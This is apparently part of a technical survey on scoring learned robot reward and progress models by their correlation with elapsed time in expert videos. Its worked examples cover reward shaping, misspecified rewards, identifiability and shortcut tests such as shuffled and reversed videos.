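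The same curve is also the accumulated reward of an expert who receives a positive reward of $1/T$ at every step. Progress can therefore be a value if the reward at each step is negative, or an accumulated reward if it is positive. Yang and colleagues assume positive rewards, which fits accumulated reward, but their conclusion is about value.

Using $t/T$ as a value across many demonstrations is also difficult because $T$ differs between them. Suppose one expert starts close to the goal and needs 50 frames, while another starts further away and needs 100. Both pass through the same state 25 frames before the end. The label for that state is 0.5 in the shorter video and 0.75 in the longer one, so no function of the state can match both. A fixed penalty of 1/100 per remaining frame would give the state 0.75 in both videos, but the shorter video would then start at about 0.5 instead of 0. VOC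 gives both labellings the same score because they put the frames within each video in the same order.

A good estimate of progress can also produce a falling reward. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, estimate progress with a function $\phi$ and use it for *potential-based shaping*, which adds

$$\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

to the task's own success signal without changing which policies are optimal. Their full method also keeps track of milestones, but the basic formula is enough to show the effect. If $\phi$ rises evenly from 0 to 1 over ten steps and the discount factor is 0.9, the added reward falls from 0.09 on the first step to 0 on the last. A researcher who calculated VOC for $\phi$ would get a perfect score, while one who calculated it for the added reward would get −1.

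### Repetition, upkeep and early payoffs

The assumption is least suitable for tasks where the expert isn't supposed to move steadily towards an end state. Repetitive tasks such as wiping and stirring are the best-known examples.

*Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) describes a small experiment on an extreme case of repetition. It used a network that estimates a robot's progress to determine when the robot should replan. The network had learned normally from demonstrations of a simple task, taking drinks, with $t/T$ as the label. The experimenters then added a reversed copy to the end of each demonstration, so that the robot appeared to do the task and then undo it. Every scene now occurred twice, with labels that added up to 1. After training on these videos, the network's predictions showed no correlation with the labels.

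*Rethink Before You Execute* concludes that time labels are valid only if the scene at each moment can be distinguished from all the others. However, the mirrored videos are a harsher test than most real tasks. They give every scene an average label of 0.5, whereas a task with a few repeated movements would give the network some consistent labels to learn from. The network also received the step number as an input, which it could in principle have used to fit the labels, so part of the failure comes from how this particular network learned.

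The value can still rise when a task involves repetition. If a robot is rewarded when the batter it is stirring becomes smooth, the value rises with each stroke because fewer remain. But a single frame may not show how many strokes the robot has already made. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem for a robot that has to pick up several objects, because the first and second pick-ups can look almost identical. They conclude that progress depends on the task's history and isn't always visible in the current image. A model with memory could solve this problem.

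Memory does not help when the task is to keep things as they are. A robot that holds a tray level might earn 1 for every step on which nothing slides off, so a perfect expert earns the same reward throughout. If the task continues forever with a discount factor of 0.9, the value is always 10. If it stops at a fixed time, the value falls as the end approaches. Neither the reward nor the value rises, although $t/T$ still goes from near 0 to 1. The same is true of stirring a sauce only to keep it from burning.

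Early payoffs can make both reward and value fall along an expert's trajectory. Suppose a robot can collect one parcel per step, and the three parcels are worth 5, 3 and 1. Discounting makes it best to take the most valuable parcels first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward then falls from 5 to 3 to 1, and the value falls from 8.51 to 3.9 to 1. A worse robot that collected the parcels in reverse order would have rising rewards, so it would look more like an expert to anyone who expects reward to rise.

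### Chance

If an action can have several outcomes, the algebra above applies only to the average over those outcomes:

$$V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]$$

The *expected* next value is higher than the current one exactly when $r_t < (1-\gamma)V(s_t)$, but the value can still fall in a single recording.

Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup in one step and carries it to the shelf in the next, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. One time in five, the cup slips while the arm is carrying it and lands back on the table undamaged. The value is −2.5 before the pick-up and −1.5 with the cup in the gripper. In a run with one slip, the values are −2.5, −1.5, −2.5, −1.5 and 0. The arm makes the best choice at every step and finishes the task, but the value drops when the cup slips. On this run, the exact value function has a Spearman's rho of 0.74 with time, while a model that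 counts frames gets 1.

*Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) proves a related result for continuous time, with costs in place of rewards. The expected future cost falls if the running cost is large enough compared with the discounted value, but this is guaranteed only while the future cost is above a certain level. Closer to the target, random disturbances may push the expected cost up again.

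Discarding failed runs can make the value look more monotonic than it is, which may explain some of the steady progress in expert datasets. Suppose the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, so that the value is the probability of success. Under the expert's policy, the expected next value then equals the current one. If the probability is 0.9 before a risky step that decides the outcome, it becomes 1 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth. A dataset of only successful demonstrations leaves out the tenth run, and the value rises in all the others.

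### Experts who search or make mistakes

Burke and colleagues designed their method for experts who have to search. In their main experiment, a person guides a robot arm with an ultrasound probe over a soft container of gel to find a lump of putty that stands in for a tumour. The person can see the lump only on the ultrasound screen, and air pockets can hide it. The person may therefore find and lose a good view several times before settling on one. If the reward is the quality of the image, it will rise and fall during the search.

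They first tested the method in a grid world with a hidden target, where the true reward is highest at the target and declines with distance. In each of 100 versions of the grid, they gave three methods five demonstrations and trained a policy on each learned reward. One method was their own probabilistic ranking. Another was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the third used steadily increasing numbers between 0 and 1 as the rewards along each demonstration, much as if $t/T$ were the reward. The average returns were:

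| Method | Experts who go straight to the target | Experts who search first |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ranking | 9.51 | 7.42 |
| Maximum entropy | 9.58 | 3.31 |
| Steadily increasing reward | 7.39 | 2.77 |

The steadily increasing reward did worst even with experts who went straight to the target, where the true reward rises at every step. One likely reason is that demonstrations from different starting points give the same square different labels, the same problem described above for videos of 50 and 100 frames. With experts who searched first, the looser assumption made a much larger difference. Maximum entropy also did badly with these experts, because it tends to treat states that an expert visits often as valuable, and a searching expert visits many useless ones.

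For the ultrasound task, Burke and colleagues compared the learned rewards with human preferences on about 5,000 images from ten demonstrations. Probabilistic ranking matched those preferences better than the steadily increasing reward did. Its formula allows the reward to dip, but that wasn't enough by itself. The researchers also trained a version without the autoencoder, the part of the network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Without it, the learned reward rose almost steadily with time, and the results were similar to those of the steadily increasing reward.

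This makes sense because the training labels always count the later image as the better one. A flexible network can satisfy them by memorizing small details that reveal when each image was taken. To recognize a poor image late in a search, the network has to treat it like similar poor images from earlier. Repeated scenes ruined the time labels in the mirrored videos, but they help here as long as poor images are more common early in the demonstrations than late.

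Mistakes, unlike searching, raise the question of which policy's value the model should estimate. Suppose the expert in the corridor, with a cost of 1 per step, goes from square 1 to square 2, steps back by mistake, and then walks to the goal in square 4. Under an optimal policy, the values of the six positions are −3, −2, −3, −2, −1 and 0, so the value falls at the mistake. If the values instead count the steps this expert actually had left, they are −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, which rise throughout. Ranking the positions by elapsed time gives the same order as this second set of values, so it also treats the step back as progress.

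Such errors do occur in real demonstrations. In a set of cloth-handling recordings, *UR-VC* (2026) estimates that progress went backwards in 13.4% of the frames, although the time label rises in every frame.

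## What can a perfect score fail to detect?

A learned reward function can have a perfect score of 1 and still make a robot do the wrong thing, and a perfectly good reward function can score −1. Both can happen even without the problems in the last section, when the expert makes no mistakes, the quantity of interest rises at every step, and there are unlimited recordings.

### The sizes of the rewards

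Suppose a task has four states, A, B, C and G, where G is the goal and reaching it ends the run. The agent collects a state's reward on each step it spends there, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert goes from A through B and C to G. From C, an agent can either move to G or stay in C indefinitely.

Suppose the learned rewards for A, B, C and G are 0, 1, 2 and 3. They rise at every step, so rho and tau are both 1. But an agent that stays in C forever earns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while one that moves on to G earns only 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so the best policy under this reward is to stop one step short of the goal. If the reward for G is 300 instead, rho and tau are still 1, but moving on to G earns 2 + 0.9 × 300 = 272, so the best policy is to finish.

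If C pays $c$ and G pays $g$, finishing is better when

$$c + \gamma g > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad g > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the goal's reward must be more than ten times that of the state before it. Goal rewards of 19 and 21 therefore lead to opposite behaviour here, and no ordinal score can distinguish them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal's reward must be more than a hundred times that of the state before it. A goal reward of 30 would be large enough at 0.9 but far too small at 0.99, so the same learned function can be good or bad depending on a discount factor that its developers may not have chosen yet.

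A reward equal to progress has this fault. In a 30-frame video, progress is 29/30 in the second-to-last frame and 1 in the last, so a robot that can collect 29/30 repeatedly has no reason to finish if finishing ends the run. If the run instead continues and the agent keeps collecting G's reward, finishing is better whenever $g > c$, so only the order of the rewards matters for this choice.

The expert's behaviour isn't optimal under the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the expert left C. This reward function therefore fails the consistency condition of inverse reinforcement learning, even though it passes the rank test.

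Using a correlation that takes account of sizes does not solve the problem. Pearson's correlation with elapsed time is 1 for the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only 0.78 for 0, 1, 2 and 300, so it is higher for the reward under which the agent never finishes. There is no reason why a good reward should rise in equal steps, as time does.

Even the ground-truth reward is not enough of a standard if we compare only the order of states. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 300 and the learned ones are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their rank correlation across the states is 1, yet they disagree about the best behaviour. *LEMUR* (2026), which concerns learning rewards for several objectives from preferences, warns that correlation over individual states can be high even when the learned reward puts whole behaviours in the wrong order. The reverse also happened in its experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged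 robot, a method called FPbRL ranked whole behaviours better despite a much weaker correlation over individual states. (Readers should note that *LEMUR* uses the name VOC for Pearson's correlation on the raw values, which is a different measure from the one in this section.)

### States the expert never visits

Suppose B also leads to a fifth state, D, where the agent can stay and the learned reward is 1,000. The expert never goes to D, so the outputs along the expert's path are still 0, 1, 2 and 300, and the score is still 1. From B, following the expert is worth 1 + 0.9 × 272 = 245.8, while moving to D and staying there is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,001. In the cup example, D could be the state where the cup is in the rubbish bin.

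The score would be the same if the reward in D were 0 or −1,000. An expert's path usually covers only a small part of what could happen, so the score leaves much of the reward function unchecked. On a ten-by-ten grid, an expert who takes the shortest route between opposite corners without diagonal steps visits 19 squares, and the rewards in the other 81 have no effect on the score.

More demonstrations help only if they include different states, but competent experts tend to stay on good routes. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* that even unlimited expert data can't rank all trajectories. The data imply that the expert's way of moving the cup is at least as good as any other, but not whether dropping the cup on the floor is worse than leaving it on the table. People's preferences between two poor attempts can supply this information,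 so Sikchi and colleagues combine preferences with demonstrations.

For a robot in training, the missing states matter from the start, since an untrained robot spends most of its time doing things that an expert would not do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained to rank expert frames can't give a meaningful reward elsewhere, and may overestimate it. In Rank2Reward they therefore train a second network to estimate the probability $q$ that a state comes from the expert's recordings rather than the robot's attempts. The reward becomes

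$$\hat r(s) = p(s)\left(\frac{q(s)}{1-q(s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the ranking network's estimate that the state is further along than the start, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly unfamiliar states count against the robot. With $\alpha = 1$, a state that looks nearly finished ($p = 0.9$) but unlike anything the expert did ($q = 0.1$) gets a reward of 0.1. A familiar state halfway through the task ($p = 0.5$, $q = 0.5$) gets 0.5. The ranking network's VOC on expert videos is the same with or without this correction, although the correction may decide whether the robot learns the task.

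*Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need training data on bad behaviour, gives a real example. In a recording from the researchers' own robot, all the reward models they tested predicted high rewards despite faults that people would object to. The models gave too much weight to signs of progress that were only correlated with success in their training data, and penalized bad behaviour too little. A test on expert videos can't reveal a missing penalty, because a good expert does nothing that should be penalized.

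### A good reward with the worst possible score

The examples so far are bad rewards that pass, but potential-based shaping can make a good reward fail. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Xu and colleagues used estimated progress as the potential $\Phi$, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that using any function of the state as $\Phi$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

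Suppose an expert takes three steps and earns rewards of 1, 2 and 3, without discounting. The four states it visits, including the terminal state, have potentials of 0, 4, 5 and 0.

| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The original rewards have a tau of 1 and the shaped rewards have a tau of −1, but both rank all policies in the same order. Without discounting, the shaping terms sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because each potential in between is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Both the start and end potentials are 0, so shaping doesn't change the return. With discounting, if the potential is 0 in any state that ends the run, shaping lowers the return of every run by $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of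 the starting state. All runs from the same start therefore keep their order.

An agent also can't accumulate shaping reward by going in circles. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). If the agent in the example goes back from the state with potential 5 to the one with potential 4, it loses 1, and it gains 1 when it returns. By contrast, an agent could repeatedly collect a plain bonus for entering a state by leaving and re-entering it. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to bonuses that were not differences in potential.

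Shaping can produce a score of −1 whatever the original rewards are. The potentials of the two middle states can have any value, so shaping can turn the first two rewards into any two numbers, and the third is whatever remains of the total. The same is true of longer paths that never repeat a state. Any reward function can therefore be shaped to put the rewards along such an expert path in any order without changing the optimal policies. Some methods for comparing two reward functions first remove the effect of shaping, but a rank score along one path doesn't.

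Using values instead of rewards has the same problem, because shaping changes the value of each state from $V(s)$ to $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. In the corridor with a reward of −1 per step, the values of the four squares are −3, −2, −1 and 0. With potentials of −6, −4, −2 and 0, the agent gets 1 for a step towards the goal, −1 for standing still and −3 for a step back. It should still walk straight to the goal, but the values now fall from 3 to 0 along the way, so a model that predicted them exactly would score −1. If the potentials equal the original values, the new values are all 0 and don't rise at all.

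Shaping doesn't change the *advantage* of an action, which is the return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards, minus the value of the state. In square 2 of the corridor, under the optimal policy, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step back, under all three versions of the reward. These advantages determine what the agent should do. But an optimal expert only takes actions with an advantage of 0, so the advantage is constant along an optimal trajectory and there is no order to check. Checking whether the advantage is right would require looking at actions that the expert didn't take.

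### What the expert's behaviour leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, gives a general test of whether evidence about a reward function is sufficient for a given purpose. The evidence is sufficient exactly when any two reward functions that would produce the same evidence would also serve the purpose equally well, even if the evidence doesn't single out one reward function.

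Skalse and colleagues apply this to data such as demonstrations and comparisons, but it works for a rank score too. Here the purpose is to find an optimal policy:

| Change to the reward function | Rank score on the expert's path | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | Same | Same |
| Raise G's reward from 3 to 300 | Same | Different |
| Raise D's reward from 0 to 1,000 | Same | Different |
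| Add shaping with potentials 0, 4, 5 and 0 | Falls from 1 to −1 | Same |

Any transformation that preserves the order of the reward function's outputs leaves the score unchanged. Ng and colleagues showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, only potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Apart from multiplication by a positive number, few changes preserve both the score and the optimal policies in every environment.

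Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of information leaves less ambiguity than either alone when each resolves ambiguity that the other leaves. This is a reason to use a rank score together with a test of whether the expert's behaviour is optimal under the learned reward. If the tester knows how the environment works, the optimality test rejects both the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the reward of 1,000 in D. The rank score rejects the all-zero reward.

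Some bad rewards pass both tests. Suppose the reward is 1,000 per step in D but −9,000 for the move from B to D. Going to D is now worth 1 − 9,000 + 9,000 = 1, much less than the 245.8 for following the expert, so the expert's behaviour is optimal again. But a robot that starts in D, or is placed there, will stay there forever. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, demonstrations from an optimal policy leave the rewards in unvisited states effectively unconstrained, except that the rewards for the steps leading there may have to compensate for them.

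A perfect score also can't show which goal the expert was pursuing. In the expert's room, the reward for putting the cup on the shelf and the reward for emptying the table are both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 over the five steps. Without discounting, suitable potentials turn both into 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives a perfect score. But the two rewards still favour different behaviour in a room with a rubbish bin.

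Lazzati and Metelli describe three ways to act on such a set of possible rewards. A best-case method picks any reward from the set and uses the policy that is optimal for it. They consider this too optimistic, because the chosen reward may not be the expert's. A worst-case method picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the set, which can make it overcautious. It also needs an arbitrary limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the possible loss is infinite. Their own method averages over the set. Choosing a reward because its output rises along the expert's path is still a best-case method, since rewards for the wrong goal can rise just as steadily.

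Chance adds another ambiguity when the reward depends on the outcome of an action. Suppose a robot's cup slips on one carry in five. Adding −1 to the reward for each successful carry and 4 for each slip changes the average reward by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the best policy for this robot stays the same. With a worn gripper that slips half the time, the same additions raise the average reward by 1.5 per attempt, which could make dropping the cup worthwhile. An expert video in which the cup never slips would not reveal the 4 added for slips. Skalse and colleagues show that when the new environment differs from the old one in enough places, the learned reward in the new environment can be essentially anything.

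### Comparisons with and without errors

An error-free ranking of all possible runs would provide comparisons that a single expert path lacks. In the task with states A, B, C and G, it would settle whether to stay in C or finish, because it would compare those two runs directly. But when outcomes depend on chance, even this ranking may not identify the best policy.

For example, a robot can reliably put a cup on the lower shelf, or try for the top shelf and drop the cup on the floor half the time. Suppose the floor is worth 1, the lower shelf 2 and the top shelf 4. Trying for the top shelf is worth 2.5 on average, so the robot should try. If the top shelf is worth only 2.5, the average is 1.75 and it shouldn't. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

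A person who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Reward learning often assumes that people choose between two runs according to Burke and colleagues' formula, which gives the probability of choosing the better run as $1/(1+\exp(-\Delta))$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in return. Such a person would prefer the top shelf to the lower one 88% of the time if the top shelf is worth 4, and 62% of the time if it is worth 2.5, so the size of the difference can be inferred from how often they make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, between pieces of runs as well as whole ones, the reward for every possible transition can be worked out exactly. This result depends heavily on the formula, and the inferred sizes may be wrong if people make mistakes in some other pattern.

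Frames from a video don't provide this information, even though Burke and colleagues and Yang and colleagues train their networks with the same formula. In a recording of an expert who goes straight to the goal, the frame closer to the goal always comes later. The formula fits such data best when the difference between the network's outputs for the two frames is infinite. The differences a network learns must therefore come from things such as its architecture and when training stops, and they don't measure how much better one state is than another.

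### Correct rankings and the wrong best action

Estimators that learn from rankings can also choose the wrong reward even when every ranking is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves this with a three-action *bandit*, a problem in which the agent makes a single choice and the run ends. The true rewards of the actions are 1, 0 and 0.

Four demonstrators have tried the task. One always takes the first action. Two take the first action 5% of the time and the second action otherwise. The fourth always takes the third action. Their expected rewards are 1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. The estimator receives three correct comparisons, which rank each of the other demonstrators above the fourth.

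The estimator follows T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, and selects the reward that makes the observed comparisons most probable under the formula above. In the proof, the rewards for the three actions must be nonnegative and add up to 1.

| Rewards for the three actions | Probability of each comparison with a mediocre demonstrator | Probability of the comparison with the best demonstrator | All three together |
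|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (true) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 0, 1, 0 (learned) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The estimator returns 0, 1 and 0 because two of the comparisons involve people who nearly always take the second action. An agent trained on this reward takes the second action every time and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1. The same proposition includes a similar result for maximum-entropy methods, where many demonstrators who always choose the worse of two actions outweigh one who nearly always chooses the better action.

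Part of this failure comes from the formula rather than the use of rankings. The learned reward leaves the best and worst demonstrators tied, while the true reward gets all three comparisons right, so counting correct comparisons would favour the true reward. But the rewards 0.4, 0.6 and 0 also get all three right, and they too make the second action look best. The data don't include the comparison between the best demonstrator and a mediocre one, which would show that these rewards are wrong.

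The proof doesn't apply directly to VOC, because it concerns comparisons between demonstrators, while VOC compares moments within a single run. VOC still leaves out a similar comparison, though. It checks whether C ranks above B and G above C, but an agent in B has to choose between C and D, and the expert's recording doesn't include D.

### A necessary check, or a test of values

Researchers who use VOC can reply that they treat it as a check a good reward function must pass before anyone spends time on harder tests, not as proof that the reward is right. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* calculates VOC only on clean, successful demonstrations, and uses separate tests for whether the final value predicts success and whether the value drops and recovers around a retry. Liu and colleagues make VOC one of many measures in RoboValue, and warn that a strong correlation with forward progress can hide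 errors in intermediate judgements.

This reply works for the problems of size and coverage. In both, bad reward functions pass, which is acceptable for a necessary check as long as someone also runs the other tests. The reply doesn't work for shaping, because if a reward can score −1 and still have exactly the right optimal policies, a high score isn't necessary for a good reward.

The other reply is that VOC was meant to test estimates of value or progress, not rewards. This answers the shaping problem, provided the developers say in advance which quantity they are estimating. If a model should predict the value in the corridor with a reward of −1 per step, the outputs 3, 2, 1 and 0 are wrong, even though they would be right for a shaped version of the same reward. Ma and colleagues meet this requirement because they define value as progress. Calling a model's output a "value" without naming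 the reward behind it isn't enough, because we then don't know whether it should rise.

The reply also makes size less of a problem. Suppose A, B, C and G have values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the agent always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value. It then goes from C to G, although it would stay in C forever if the same numbers were rewards. Size matters again when moves have random outcomes. If the move to G fails half the time and sends the agent back to A, the average value of trying is 1.5, so the agent would stay in C, where the value is 2. If G had a value of 300, the average would be 150 and the agent would try the move, even though the order of the values is the same. The reply also doesn't help with coverage, because a value of 1,000 in D would still attract the agent away from the expert's path.

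Developers can more safely use an estimate that might be wrong in size or in unfamiliar states if they keep a reliable signal of success as the reward and use the learned function only as a potential. Suppose the potential of D is mistakenly 1,000 and that of B is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from B to D adds 899 to the reward, but every later step in D subtracts 100. The discounted total of these changes is −1, the same as the agent would get from shaping on any other route from B. The mistake may slow down learning, but it can't change which policies are optimal. The programmer must set the potential to 0 in every state that ends the run. Otherwise an agent could get more reward by ending the run wherever the predicted progress is highest, whether or not the task is done.

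## Do high scores show that a model recognises progress?

A model can get a high VOC because it recognises how much of the task is done, or because it gives later frames higher values only because they come later. The second method is called the *elapsed-time shortcut*. On an expert video, both methods put the frames in the same order, so VOC can't distinguish them. To find out which one a model uses, researchers have shuffled frames, played videos backward and changed the instructions.

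### The first large test

Ma and colleagues first applied VOC to 1,000 trajectories, 20 from each of 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, rated the shuffled frames, and LIV rated the same videos. Most of Gemini's VOC scores were well above zero. LIV's scores looked random when it was given the goal as a sentence, but were only slightly lower than Gemini's when it was given the goal as a picture.

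As Ma and colleagues point out, a network that only measures image similarity can produce rising values when the goal is the video's own last frame, because the frames tend to look more and more like it. A high VOC is therefore weaker evidence of understanding the task when the goal is an image than when it is a sentence.

The researchers then tried 250 household tasks on ALOHA, a two-armed robot, with two recordings per task. The tasks included folding a dress and removing three gears from a board. The median VOC was 0.12, and just over 60% of the scores were positive. Guessing could have done as well, since about 70% of its scores would be positive if the calculation includes the labelled first frame.

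Adding one worked example to the prompt, a shuffled recording of the same task with the correct percentages, raised the median to 0.37 and the share of positive scores to 90%, which guessing can't explain. On 13 tasks with many recordings, the average kept rising as the researchers added up to five examples. But part of the gain may have little to do with the particular task, since examples from other tasks also helped, though less. Ma and colleagues suggest that these examples convey the format of the answer and a general idea of progress.

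### Is the model or the data at fault?

Ma and colleagues use VOC both to evaluate models, given expert videos, and to evaluate videos, given a good model. This is circular unless there is separate evidence about the model or the videos, because a low score could mean that the model is poor, that the demonstrator was poor, or both.

Here are the average scores for some of the datasets:

| Dataset | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
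|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Dobb-E | 0.53 | – |
| Bridge | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| QT-Opt | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| DROID | −0.01 | – |
| D3Field | −0.70 | 0.54 |
| RoboNet | −0.85 | 0.24 |

(The list for GPT-4o doesn't include Dobb-E or DROID.)

The Gemini column looks like a ranking of data quality. In RT-1, Dobb-E and Bridge, people steered the robots and the cameras stayed mostly still. QT-Opt and RoboNet contain many automatic robot movements that often achieved little. DROID is a large collection of household tasks, so its score of about zero was more surprising. The researchers found that in many of its low-scoring recordings, the camera missed the robot's motion or something blocked the view of the arm or the objects. Another group had already found that a robot model performed better without DROID in its training data.

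The low score for DROID therefore pointed to a real problem with the camera view. The demonstrators may have done the tasks well. The score also doesn't show that Gemini is unable to judge household tasks, because no model can rate movements the video doesn't show.

The GPT-4o column is another reason for caution. The two models' scores are similar on RT-1 and QT-Opt, but differ by more than 1.2 on D3Field and by almost 1.1 on RoboNet. If VOC measured only the quality of the data, changing the model wouldn't change the scores this much. As discussed earlier, refusals may account for much of the difference.

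In a simulator, researchers can check the result of each attempt without relying on the model. Ma and colleagues trained policies for six simulated two-armed tasks until the policies succeeded about half the time, and recorded 1,000 attempts at each task. They classified an attempt as successful if its VOC was above 0.5, which was right 71% of the time, or 75% with a worked example in the prompt. Asking the model directly whether the task had succeeded gave the right answer 62% of the time.

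So VOC contains some information about success, but not much about any single video. The scores for failed attempts were spread roughly evenly from −1 to 1. If the spread were exactly even, a quarter of the failures would score above 0.5. A failed attempt can also score high if it goes well until the last second, when the cup falls off the shelf, because nearly all its frames are still in order.

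OpenGVL's public leaderboard includes two hidden tasks, on which its organisers test models only on request so that developers can't train on them. Every recording of these tasks shows the task being completed. Budzianowski and colleagues also use the benchmark's models to find faulty recordings in public datasets. They tested all models with a single prompt and one setting for output randomness, and leave the effect of both on VOC to future work. A low score might therefore also be due to the prompt's wording.

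### What happened without shuffling

Ma and colleagues exposed the elapsed-time shortcut by leaving the frames in chronological order. On the simulated attempts, VOC then rose to high values for both successes and failures. The two sets of scores had almost the same distribution, so VOC no longer helped to show whether the robot had succeeded. When the researchers plotted the predictions for many videos together, they saw a few straight, rising lines, whereas the curves from shuffled frames varied from video to video.

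They hypothesise that vision-language models learn from videos whose frames are in order, so the order itself becomes a cue. Another of their experiments also shows how strong this cue is. They paired recordings of each of 13 tasks with the correct task description and the 12 wrong ones. When the frames were shuffled, the correct description produced the highest average VOC for 9 of the 13 tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. When the frames were in order, VOC was high whichever description was used.

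The result with shuffled frames shows that the model uses the description. It is less clear that the model rates progress differently when the description is wrong, because in many of these cases it refused to answer, with the output that the frames and the description were unrelated. If those refusals count as −1, they lower the averages for wrong descriptions even if the model rates frames the same way.

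Shuffling does not remove another shortcut. The prompt identifies the first frame, so a model can rank the others by how different they look from it. Suppose a robot pushes a box steadily from left to right. Ranking the frames by the box's distance from its starting point gives a VOC of 1, whether the instruction was to push the box right or left. A good score on shuffled frames shows that the model can recover the order of events, which is easier than judging whether they make progress towards the goal.

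### Reward from videos in order

A robot that learns as it works needs a reward at each moment, before the rest of the video exists. Many newer reward models therefore receive the frames up to the present, in order. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose vision-language model in this way. The researchers prompt the model with the statement that the video shows a robot completing a given task, and ask whether the statement is true. The reward is the log probability the model gives to the word "True". This avoids having the model write numbers, which the researchers think is where small open models go wrong when rating 30 shuffled frames.

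The method raised VOC dramatically for the two open models that Chen and colleagues tested on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment:

| Model | Percentages for shuffled frames | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Gemini may have done worse because Google's interface forces the prompt into a chat format, which also lowered the open models' scores. On 497 successful recordings from the researchers' own benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 0.32 to 0.94.

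But TOPReward replaces written percentages with a probability and also shows the frames in order instead of shuffled. The second change makes the elapsed-time shortcut possible again, because the model sees a longer video for each later frame. These figures don't show how much each change contributes to the improvement.

Chen and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that a reward that doesn't depend on the instruction could still follow progress closely on successful demonstrations, so VOC can't be the only test. They therefore calculated the reward for each of 150 complete successful recordings under right and wrong instructions. The average was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. These averages are logarithms, equivalent to typical probabilities of 19% and 0.6%.

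They conclude that the rewards depend on the instruction and not just on the position in the video. This is convincing for complete videos, since the video stayed the same and only the instruction changed. But it doesn't explain why the reward rises *during* a video. A model could check whether the scene fits the instruction and then raise its output as time passes. Such a model would pass this test and also have a high VOC. To detect it, we need a video in which the task is being undone.

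### Playing the video backward

Liu and colleagues include such videos in RoboValue, which has 2,792 test trajectories for 35 tasks for two-armed robots. People steering the robots recorded expert demonstrations as well as errors, successful and failed corrections, tasks with repeated scenes, and different valid ways of doing the same task. The researchers also repeated many of the tests with a different robot or in different surroundings.

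For Cycle-VOC, they play a successful recording forward and then backward as one continuous video. A cup goes from the table to the shelf and then back to the table. The predictions should rise in the first half and fall in the second:

$$\text{Cycle-VOC} = \frac{\rho_{\text{forward}} + \rho_{\text{backward}}}{2}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{forward}}$ is Spearman's correlation between the predictions and a rising order, and $\rho_{\text{backward}}$ is their correlation with a falling order in the second half. A model that needs earlier frames can still use the forward half when it rates the backward half.

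To show what the test detects, Liu and colleagues included an artificial model whose output rises linearly with time, whatever the video shows. On Cycle-VOC, it gets 1 for the forward half and −1 for the backward half, which average to 0.

Memory-VOC tests for the opposite fault, failing to remember what has already happened. It uses the same formula as ordinary VOC, but on long tasks in which the scene returns to a similar state after the robot has done more of the work. For example, the arm may return to the same position after putting away each of several objects. The clock gets a perfect score here too, so a high Memory-VOC alone doesn't show that a model remembers anything.

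The table gives results for the clock and some of the models, multiplied by 100:

| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 |
| TOPReward-8B | 81.5 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 83.4 | 43.0 | 81.8 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 88.5 | 52.2 |
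| Flora | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 |

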